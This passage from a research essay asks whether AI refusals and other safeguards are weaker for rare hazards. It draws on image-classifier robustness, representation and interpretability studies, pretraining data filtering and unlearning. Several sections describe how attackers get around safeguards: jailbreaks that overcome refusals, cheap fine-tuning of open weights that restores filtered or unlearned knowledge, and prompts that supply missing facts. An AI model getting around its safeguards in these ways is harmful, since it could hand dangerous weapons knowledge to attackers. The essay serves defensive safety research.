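RoBal's result for trucks is probably inflated. Wu and colleagues showed that some rebalancing methods interfere with the PGD attack without making the classifier safer. One method seemed to raise accuracy under attack from 29% to 39%, but under AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, it was no better than plain adversarial training. Yue and colleagues found a similar problem with one of RoBal's components, and Cho and colleagues tested the tail class only with PGD.

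The prediction that adversarial training does worse than ordinary training on rare classes holds only for mild attacks. Cho and colleagues confirmed it on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Wu and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained classifier at the usual 8/255, and it got every image wrong, so adversarial training could not have done worse.

Rebalancing works much less well when the tail class has very few examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, so at a ratio of 50 the rarest class has only 10. At that ratio, the balanced teacher's accuracy under attack was 5.2% on the ten rarest classes and 16.7% overall. At a ratio of 5, where the rarest class has 100 images, the figures were 20.9% and 24.1%. Rebalancing closed most of the gap on both datasets when the rarest class had about 100 images, but not when it had 10. This part of the problem is due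 to a shortage of examples, which the ln *r* term doesn't account for.

More varied examples seem to help with that shortage. Yue and colleagues added data augmentation, training the classifier on randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of the images. Earlier studies had found that augmentation alone did not make classifiers more robust on balanced data, but it did on long-tailed data. Augmentation combined with balanced softmax beat RoBal by 6.7 percentage points under AutoAttack. Altering the images in only one way rarely helped, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the diversity of the examples.

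Some classes are also weak for reasons unrelated to rarity. In *TAET*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that cats (class 3) stayed weak under balanced softmax despite having many training images. Wu and colleagues had already found that birds, cats and deer are the least robust classes when all ten are equally common. Methods that use example counts to decide which classes need help will miss a class like this, so Wang and colleagues use high training loss instead. Similarly, a fragile safeguard against a rare harm might have been just as fragile with more data.

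### When rare classes merge

The last layer of a classifier holds one vector for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose vector best matches the image's activations. With balanced data and long training, these vectors spread out at the widest equal angles possible. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when some classes have far fewer training examples than others. It analyses the last layer by itself, letting the activations that feed into it take any values within a size limit.

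As the imbalance ratio rises, the vectors of the minority classes move closer together, and above a certain ratio they become identical. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. The classifier then gives all minority classes the same probability for any given image. Their proof covers only the limit of infinite imbalance, but in numerical solutions the vectors merge at a finite ratio, and minority collapse also occurred in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the predicted ratio for collapse closely matched the observed one.

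In another experiment, each minority class stayed at five or six images while images were added to the majority classes. By the time the majority classes were 1,000 times as large as the minority classes, accuracy on the minority classes had fallen, even though no rare examples had been removed. Superposition theory offers a rival explanation, a lack of dimensions, but it doesn't fit well here because the last layer of such networks usually has many more dimensions than there are classes.

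Vectors that lie close together should also make attacks easier, as overlapping directions did in the toy models. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) tested this in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, using CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Pushing the vectors apart during adversarial training raised tail accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.1% to 14.9%. Adding a penalty that kept the attacked training images close to what is typical of their class raised it to 20.0%. The average over all classes rose from 17.3% to 27.4%, so tail accuracy was still below average.

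### A harm category is not a class

Harm categories are more like subgroups within a single "refuse" class than like classes with their own labels, which considerably weakens the analogy between rare harms and rare classes. A language model can refuse both fraud and weapons requests without telling them apart, whereas an image classifier has to tell trucks from ships.

As with shared directions in superposition, minority collapse would be a problem for refusals only if rare hazards merged with something harmless. For a choice between refusing and answering, *r* becomes the ratio of harmless to harmful requests overall, so it shifts the threshold equally for fraud and for a niche weapon, with no extra ln *r* penalty for the rarer category.

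A shared label could make a large difference to how well a model learns a rare class. Trucks made up 0.7% of Cho and colleagues' training images, and a model given plain adversarial training recognized only 12.7% of trucks when the images weren't attacked. Child sexual abuse was about as rare in Kumar and colleagues' safety-training prompts, yet their models gave no harmful answers in that category. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but training on other harm categories can evidently help with a rare one in a way that training on other image classes can't.

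Even so, a rare subgroup can be fragile inside a class that has many training images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, looked for atypical images, such as an unusual species among the birds. They defined an image's memorization value as the probability that a classifier labels it correctly when it is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. A high value means that the classifier doesn't learn to recognize the image from the others in its class. In CIFAR-100, about 40% of training images had a value above 0.15.

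Adversarial training fitted these atypical images almost perfectly. On new images that resembled them, accuracy climbed to about 40% without an attack but stayed near 10% under attack, however long training went on. The attack overturned about three quarters of the correct answers. For typical images, accuracy was 85% without an attack and 44% with one, so the attack overturned about half. Xu and colleagues think this happens because robustness takes far more examples to learn than plain accuracy does, and an atypical image has only a few others like it.

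This is probably the best support in image research for the idea that refusals about rare hazards are fragile, because robustness is lower on atypical images than on typical ones with the same label. But Xu and colleagues selected images by how hard they were to learn from the rest of the class, rather than by counting each kind. Some were misleading as well as rare, such as a plate that looked like an apple. A request about an obscure hazard might count as typical by this measure if it resembles ordinary harmful requests.

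In adversarial training, including the atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical images, from 92% to 85% without an attack and from 52% to 44% under attack. If refusals behave the same way, adding rare, atypical cases to safety training could weaken refusals in common cases. But Xu and colleagues saw no such drop in ordinary training, and safety training is usually more like ordinary training than adversarial training.

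### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers also study rare subgroups in work on subpopulation shift, where the mix of subgroups differs between training and use. They usually measure worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it performs worst. This measure suits safeguards because attackers can choose the category where a safeguard is weakest.

A standard test is Waterbirds, in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the usual training set, 95% of the birds appear against a matching background, so a waterbird on land is rare. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training reached 90.7% accuracy on average but 64.9% on the worst-performing group. Two methods that emphasize difficult examples raised that group's accuracy to 73.1% and 79.1%, without labels for each image's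 group and with no loss of average accuracy. When every training image had a matching background, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell to 46.4%.

These errors happen without an attacker, so in a safeguard they would count as baseline failures. The classifier makes them because it has learned to use the background as a clue, and that clue is wrong in the rare groups, so the cause is more specific than rarity.

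A model in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can separate the two. It extends the two-class Gaussian model to subgroups by giving each input two features, which here can stand for the bird and the background. Suppose both features are equally easy to read, at the strength used in the paper's main example, and two groups each make up 47.5% of the training data and the other two 2.5% each. If the rare groups are the birds on the wrong background, the formulas give 71% accuracy on the rare groups and 97% on the common ones. If instead 95% of both kinds of bird appear on water, the rare groups are the birds on land. The group sizes are the same, but accuracy is 92% in all four groups, as with balanced data, because the background no longer helps to predict the bird and the best classifier ignores it.

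Rarity doesn't reduce accuracy in the second case, at least if the model has enough examples to learn from. Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy over the four groups for 117,649 training mixtures. The best tenth all reached at least 91.8%, compared with 92.1% for a perfectly balanced mixture, so a dataset can be quite unbalanced without lowering average accuracy much.

For refusals, the subject of a request could act like the background. If nearly all the training requests about an obscure branch of chemistry are harmless, the model learns to treat the subject itself as a reason to answer, and the rare harmful request is like a waterbird on land. If the proportion of harmful requests is the same as for other subjects, the model has no such misleading clue, however rarely the subject comes up. If this is right, developers should check the mix of harmful and harmless requests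 within each subject as well as each category's share of the safety data.

Balancing the known groups may not be enough against someone who changes what a rare request looks like. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested classifiers after changing the make-up of the rare group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a method with excellent worst-group accuracy on the original data lost about 34.7% when the kinds of image in the rare group changed.

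## How often a model must see a concept to represent it clearly

In the image experiments, researchers chose how many examples each class had. With a language model, they have to count afterwards how often a concept appeared in the training data, which is possible only if the developer publishes that data. They also need to measure how clearly the trained model represents the concept. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) did both for factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument.

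### One formula for a whole relation

A model should complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". While reading, it computes activations for the subject, Miles Davis, in its middle layers. At the end it computes the activations that determine the next word. Call these two lists of numbers *s* and *o*. The computation between them is long and non-linear, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

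*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

*W* is a matrix, *b* is a fixed list of numbers, and β scales *W*. The formula is called a linear relational embedding. To find *W*, researchers measure how small changes in *s* affect *o* for eight example subjects and take the average. The same formula has to work for every subject in the relation, so if it maps Miles Davis to the trumpet, it should also map Cat Stevens to the guitar.

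Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same answer as the full model. Causality, a stricter test, is how often researchers can use the formula to change the model's answer to one they choose. They run the formula in reverse to work out, for example, how to change the activations for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar". Merullo and colleagues mostly rely on causality, because a model that gives the same answer to everything can get a high faithfulness score.

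### Thresholds in absolute numbers

Merullo and colleagues studied two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion. They used 24 relations between subjects and objects, after dropping one in which 74% of the answers were Antarctica. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 names and terms. They counted one co-occurrence each time a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, a fixed-length stretch of text. They repeated the count for eight points in training to measure how many co-occurrences each model had been trained on by then. For GPT-J, they had to count by whole documents, which gives slightly higher numbers.

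How often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, on average, correlated with causality at 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone, so it seems to matter that the model sees the two together.

Average causality was above 0.9, which the researchers consider nearly perfectly linear, for relations whose pairs had co-occurred at least this often on average:

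- about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B
- about 2,000 times for GPT-J
- about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B

Some relations below these thresholds also scored well. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but Merullo and colleagues point out that three models are too few to establish a trend with model size.

It made little difference when in training a relation passed the threshold. A relation with enough co-occurrences after the first 41 billion tokens very likely had a good linear formula already. The threshold is therefore an absolute count, not a share of the text, so a hazard can pass it while making up a very small part of the training text. A count of 1,000 co-occurrences is one per 41 million tokens after 41 billion tokens, and one per 2 billion after 2 trillion. If the same threshold held for a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, one per 20 billion would be enough.

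Each threshold is an average over a relation, so it doesn't show how often a model must see one particular fact. The formula that the model learned from better-known facts in the same relation might also work for a rare fact, or the rare fact might be an exception. The evidence is also correlational. To show that co-occurrence causes the linear structure, someone would have to pretrain a model again with altered counts, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive.

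The thresholds also come from factual relations only. Merullo and colleagues tested eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, but the correlation for these fell to 0.42, perhaps partly because co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of how often text conveys such things. For example, text can make clear what a historian does without using the words "researching history". None of the relations was about harm, and "this substance is dangerous" could behave like either a factual or a commonsense relation.

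### Knowing a fact without a clean formula

The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, and causality was 44%. But with five worked examples in the prompt, the model named the right constellation 84% of the time. It had learned the facts from very little text and could retrieve them, though not by a formula that worked for most stars.

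How much this would weaken a safeguard depends on how refusal works. If a model refuses whenever it can retrieve the fact that something is dangerous, 21 co-occurrences might be enough. If refusal needs a clear linear signal, the same hazard might not trigger it reliably. This second possibility is plausible because Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal off by removing one direction.

Co-occurrence is also a weaker predictor in a newer model. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with the object's frequency, and only 0.14 with the subject's frequency. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, since they use faithfulness instead of causality and are rank correlations instead of correlations between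 raw values. Still, the correlations for co-occurrence and the subject's frequency are considerably lower than the earlier ones, while the correlation for the object's frequency is about the same.

The model's existing associations with a subject were a better predictor. The researchers put each name into a neutral prompt, "[name] is known for", and used the name's activations to calculate which words the model was ready to produce. The higher the model's eventual answer ranked among these words, the better the linear formula worked. The correlation was 0.74 in OLMo 3 7B and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

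If prominence matters this much, rarity could even help. Chlorine is a common word, but most text about it probably concerns water treatment and cleaning, not its use as a weapon in the First World War. An obscure nerve agent appears in far fewer documents, but nearly all of them describe it as a weapon. The danger might therefore be more prominent in the model's representation of the nerve agent than in its representation of chlorine, though nobody seems to have measured this.

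In the same experiments, some obscure names evoked better-known things with similar names, a problem that fits the rarity hypothesis more closely. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel. For a star with the catalogue name "rho01 Cnc", they were "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also short for computerized numerical control. This intrusion of a common concept on a rare one is much like the interference that toy models predict for rare features. A hazard's unfamiliar name could also evoke something better known.

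Context probably offsets much of the effect of rarity. The neutral prompt gave no hint that "rho01 Cnc" was a star, whereas the prompts in Merullo and colleagues' accuracy test made the subject obvious, and their model did well on stars. A request that mentions an obscure agent usually includes some context too, although an attacker can choose that context.

The number of possible answers also matters. Rohweder and colleagues found that the formula did worse than expected for people's fathers and mothers, where nearly every subject has a different answer, and better than expected for the gender of a name, where there are only two. Whether something is dangerous is closer to the gender question. A model may therefore be able to tell that a rare substance is hazardous with a much weaker representation than it would need to explain how to make it.

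Larger models may not be better at recalling the rarest facts. *LMEnt* (2025) trained models of three sizes, from 170 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and tracked which passages mentioned each person, place or thing, even if only by an alias or a pronoun. Larger models recalled more of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts. Frequency did not fully determine what the models retained. Between checkpoints, the largest model learned about 8% of facts it had seen 1 to 10 times, and forgot about 5% of those it had seen more than 1,000 times. These models are much smaller than current ones, so the cut-off of 100 passages may not apply to larger models.

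### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Unlike linear relational embeddings, sparse autoencoders don't need a list of facts to test, because they search a model's activations for whatever features they can find. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features in the larger two were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest had about 12 million live features.

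The researchers then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature of their own, testing 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five most active features. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

Frequent concepts almost always had a feature, rare ones often had none, and the larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have its own feature was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens.

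By this rule, an autoencoder would need on the order of a billion live features to be likely to find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is more than 80 times as many live features as the largest autoencoder had. If only about a third of the features were live, as in that autoencoder, the total would have to be nearly 3 billion. Templeton and colleagues also expect training data to grow in proportion to the number of features.

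But a concept that appears once per billion tokens appears 2,000 times in 2 trillion tokens of text. If most of those appearances tied the concept to the same fact, the count would be above the threshold for OLMo-7B. The following table compares the two scales. It treats appearances and co-occurrences as the same, which makes it easier for the rarer concepts to reach the threshold.

| Frequency in text | Count in 2 trillion tokens | Live features needed to find it | Reference point |
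|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2 million | about 1 million | Smallest autoencoder |
| 1 in 12 million | about 170,000 | about 12 million | Largest autoencoder |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2,000 | about 1 billion | Templeton and colleagues' example |
| 1 in 2 billion | 1,000 | about 2 billion | Threshold for OLMo-7B |
| 1 in 95 billion | 21 | about 95 billion | Stars and constellations |

The values in the second and fourth rows differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Between them, a model may well represent a concept clearly even though the autoencoder has no feature for it.

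### Missing from the model, or missed by the tool?

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into a missing feature, because a model can combine several features to refer to one concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. They also found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and tens of streets in many of them, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

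Like the model, an autoencoder learns from examples, so it could miss rare concepts even if the model represented every concept equally well. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text very similar to the model's pretraining data. Concepts that were rare in the model's data were therefore also rare in the autoencoder's, and the researchers couldn't tell which shortage limited what the autoencoder found.

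One way to find out is to keep the model fixed and train the autoencoder on more examples of the rare subject. Muhamed, Diab and Smith did this in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They used a few thousand tokens of physics writing to search a large general corpus for similar text, then continued training an existing autoencoder on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they also continued training the original autoencoder on the general corpus.

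To see what the features covered, the researchers listed the ten tokens each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output, then counted how many rare physics terms appeared on at least one list. The specialized autoencoder covered a much larger share of the rare terms. They got similar results for toxic text. Since the model was the same in both cases, the first autoencoder had missed information that was in the model. The test is a little indirect, because a feature can promote a word without representing the concept well. The study also did not cover weapons.

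*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives another example of a better tool finding more. An earlier study had estimated linear formulas from a few examples and reported that they failed to predict the model's fixed vector for the answer word. The new study trained a separate probe, a simple linear readout, for each relation, tested it on subjects left out of its training, and found a linear signal in all five models. A low score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks what the test looks for.

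Finding a feature for a concept doesn't prove that the model represents the concept clearly either, because the feature may not respond to some of the text it seems to be about. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new text resembling the passages that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on it. In Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 most interpretable features responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. Human raters agreed that most of the missed texts were indistinguishable from real examples.

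Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got wider. A wider autoencoder, the obvious tool for finding rarer hazards, may therefore produce features that miss more of the relevant text. One known cause is that a general feature stops responding where a more specific one takes over, as when a "maths" feature doesn't respond to algebra. This could also be why a "weapons" feature doesn't respond to some obscure agent, so the lack of response doesn't show that the model fails to connect the agent with weapons. Tian and colleagues found almost no relation between a feature's frequency and its sensitivity, but they had to exclude rare features because each feature needed at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens.

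### Where hazards probably fall

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear concepts in pretraining data and compared the counts with how clearly a model represents each concept. The nearest evidence, from a 2025 study of how to remove concepts from models, doesn't include such counts. That study, *CRISP*, identified features for hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Most captured relevant concepts, such as viral pathogens and how diseases spread, but two features in Gemma, the smaller model, looked like mistakes. One had a label about flowers but was also active on text about viral replication, and the other had a label about financial crises but was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. This could be interference inside the model, but *CRISP* also says that the autoencoder may have mixed up the concepts or that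 the labels may have been too narrow.

Biological weapons, as a broad topic, are almost certainly not too rare for a large model to represent. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for producing them in their largest autoencoder. By their rule, a concept with its own feature there probably appears at least once in about 12 million tokens. As a rough estimate, that would be around 170,000 appearances in a corpus the size of OLMo-7B's, far above the threshold of 1,000. The rule comes from single words like "zinc", and some concepts below the cut-off do get a feature, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 17,000 appearances would be above the threshold.

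It is harder to tell whether a particular agent reaches the threshold. A name that occurs fewer than 2,000 times in GPT-J's training data can't reach it for that model, because two terms can't appear together in more documents than either appears in. In Merullo and colleagues' published counts for that data, the constellation Boötes appears 2,817 times and Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, appears 48 times. Sarin, the nerve agent used in the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, has been in the news for decades and is probably more common than Boötes. An agent that only specialists discuss may be closer to Caroline Bright. Training corpora have grown a lot since GPT-J, which raises these counts unless a developer deliberately filters out hazardous text.

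Counting by name can also be inaccurate, because many agents have trade names, code names and abbreviations that also mean something else. When *LMEnt* searched for every known alias of an entity, ignoring capitalization, precision fell to 27% as the search retrieved more passages. Searching only for the standard name with exact capitalization gave 84% precision, but this method misses passages that refer to the entity in any other way.

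Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate a term's frequency from the quality of the linear formulas, for use on models whose training data is secret. A predictor they fitted on OLMo estimated the frequency of objects in GPT-J's data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. It did badly on some of the rarer objects, such as Boötes, which it estimated to appear nearly a million times, about 350 times the true number. It was also barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often two terms appear together, which matters most here.

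My best guess from these numbers is that well-known weapons are well above the thresholds and the most obscure agents are below them, with a wide and uncertain range in between.

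## Whether models also know less about rare hazards

The main argument against worrying about fragile safeguards for rare hazards is that rarity also limits what the model knows, so an attacker who gets past the safeguard gains less. If a model has barely learned that an obscure agent is dangerous, it has probably learned even less about how to make it.

### Compliance times usefulness

The risk from an attack can be written as a product:

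risk = chance of compliance × usefulness of the answer

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure separately how often a jailbreak gets any answer other than a refusal and what share of those answers are correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of requests that get a correct answer.

Suppose an attack gets answers to 30% of fraud requests, and 60% of those answers are useful. For a rare weapon, the same attack gets answers to 60% of requests, but only 20% of those answers are useful. The attacker then gets useful answers to 18% of fraud requests and 12% of weapon requests. The weapon safeguard fails twice as often, but the attacker gets a third fewer useful answers from the same number of requests. When the safeguard fails twice as often, the rare category is riskier only if its answers are more than half as likely to be useful as those in the common category.

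This argument assumes that a useful answer about a weapon does no more harm than one about fraud. If the answer about the weapon does more than 1.5 times as much harm, the weapon is again the greater risk. The worst case for a biological weapon is far more than 1.5 times as bad as fraud, so a model would have to know very little about the weapon for the argument to be reassuring.

### What models know about rarely mentioned facts

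The classic study is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

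People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting from its training data the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, so having fewer documents probably causes lower accuracy.

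An earlier study estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts from memory alone. Newer results are mixed. The larger *LMEnt* models also did little better than the smaller ones on the rarest facts, but OLMo-7B correctly named most stars' constellations after training on very little text about them.

Useful help with a weapon would usually take more than one fact, so gaps in the model's knowledge hinder an attacker more. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time if the step is common knowledge and 80% if it is rare knowledge. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the model gets all ten steps right 60% of the time when every step is common knowledge and 11% when every step is rare knowledge.

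But a rare hazard may involve mostly common techniques. If only two of the ten steps are rare, the model gets everything right 42% of the time, which makes it about 70% as useful as in the common case. If attacks on the safeguard also succeed twice as often, the rare hazard is riskier even before counting severity.

### Making a hazard rare on purpose

Developers can also delete documents as a safeguard, not just to test a theory as Kandpal and colleagues did. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filter kept documents with only one blocked term, so it probably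 made the subject rare rather than erasing it.

The tests used biology questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one format the models chose among four answers, and in the other they rated each answer without seeing the others.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
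| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | |

The filtered model lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing in the first format and all of it in the second. It lost almost no general knowledge. The unfiltered model wasn't very good at these questions, so the experiment can't show how much a stronger model would lose.

Smaller experiments suggest that the effect of filtering grows with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their best method hid individual medical tokens instead of dropping whole documents. At the largest size, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as one trained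 with about 1/30. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that confines a subject to removable parts of the model. Its results are close to those of filtering, and it also causes more forgetting at larger scales.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some models. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved faster on viral proteins than the filtered ones did, so the gap widened. But on one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though the estimate is rough. A model can evidently learn something about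 a missing subject from related ones, so it won't necessarily lack knowledge of a hazard that is rare in its training data.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

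Other results make filtering look much less durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Training the model on just 100,000 tokens of medical articles then brought its predictions of such articles back to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data. When they also periodically made the model worse at predicting medical text during pretraining, recovery took 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

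The large difference from *Deep Ignorance* is probably mostly due to the different tests. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, while answering questions about biological threats requires specific facts.

Training on even 305 million tokens takes little computation. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, and restoring their own largest model cost about $80. Both figures assume the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, since the harmless stand-in datasets and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to create. Rarity helps the defender here, because an attacker has little to train on when few documents discuss a hazard.

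An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, prevented this. No combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tests another way of confining knowledge to removable parts of a model, says its method is likely to have the same weakness.

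### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

The filtering experiments also bear on the rarity hypothesis, because they change how often a subject appears in pretraining but keep the later safety training the same. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did badly, though, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

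Rathi and Radford think that the first model only had to learn to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. They also found that filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A model that treats unfamiliar subjects alike might refuse questions about an obscure weapon, but it would have trouble doing so while still answering questions about an equally obscure medicine. Rathi and Radford did not test these refusals against jailbreaks.

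The results for toxic text are closer to the hypothesis. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models pretrained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If so, the argument from ignorance may apply to weapons, but not to abuse, which takes no specialist knowledge to write. Making abuse rare in pretraining could therefore weaken the refusal without making the answer any less harmful.

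### Unlearning rare and common facts

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after pretraining, a process called unlearning. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether rare facts are easier to remove. They trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others, then trained the models to stop answering questions about either the common biographies or the rare ones.

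In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave it the beginning of a biography to complete, it scored about 20 points higher for the people it had seen more often. The unlearning had removed less of its knowledge about these people than its answers to the questions suggested.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, such as capitals and book authors. The common facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones in the pretraining data, and the model forgot the rare ones faster and more completely. When it stopped stating the common facts, it could still recognize them in a true-or-false test.

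These facts came from pretraining, so the result is more relevant to hazards than results from tests that add invented facts by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested unlearning on two models that handle both images and text, and found that facts from fine-tuning disappeared within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

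One of Krishnan and colleagues' three methods, training a model to reply "I don't know", had no such frequency effect. The model could still complete over 98% of the biographical details in both groups, which means the training hid rare knowledge without removing it. This method is the closest of the three to ordinary refusal training, so a jailbreak that overcomes a refusal could still reach whatever the model learned about a rare hazard.

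Other forms of unlearning are easy to reverse if the attacker has the weights. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, fine-tuning on 150,000 tokens undid a standard unlearning method, even when it was combined with filtering. Unlearning may still make sense for a hosted model, whose weights attackers don't have, and Krishnan and colleagues' results suggest that it would work best on the rarest hazards.

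### What current models know and can look up

The argument that models know too little about rare hazards to be much help was stronger when models were weaker. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, experts scored 38%, and the best models released by October 2025 scored up to 60% higher than the experts. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts. These tests cover general laboratory science, so they don't show what a model knows about an obscure agent. But they suggest that models know most of the common steps, and in the ten-step example, knowing those steps kept the answer fairly useful.

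Search tools make memory even less important. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made it less dependent on what it had seen in pretraining. The Institute reports that models can now retrieve specialized biological data online from general instructions that don't specify what to look for, although they still struggle to complete the whole design task.

O'Brien and colleagues object that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model adds little. The Institute's results suggest that it can add a lot. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet.

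Another hope is that the attack itself makes the answer worse. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax, defined as the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that disappears under attack. It makes usefulness a product too:

usefulness = normal accuracy × (1 − jailbreak tax)

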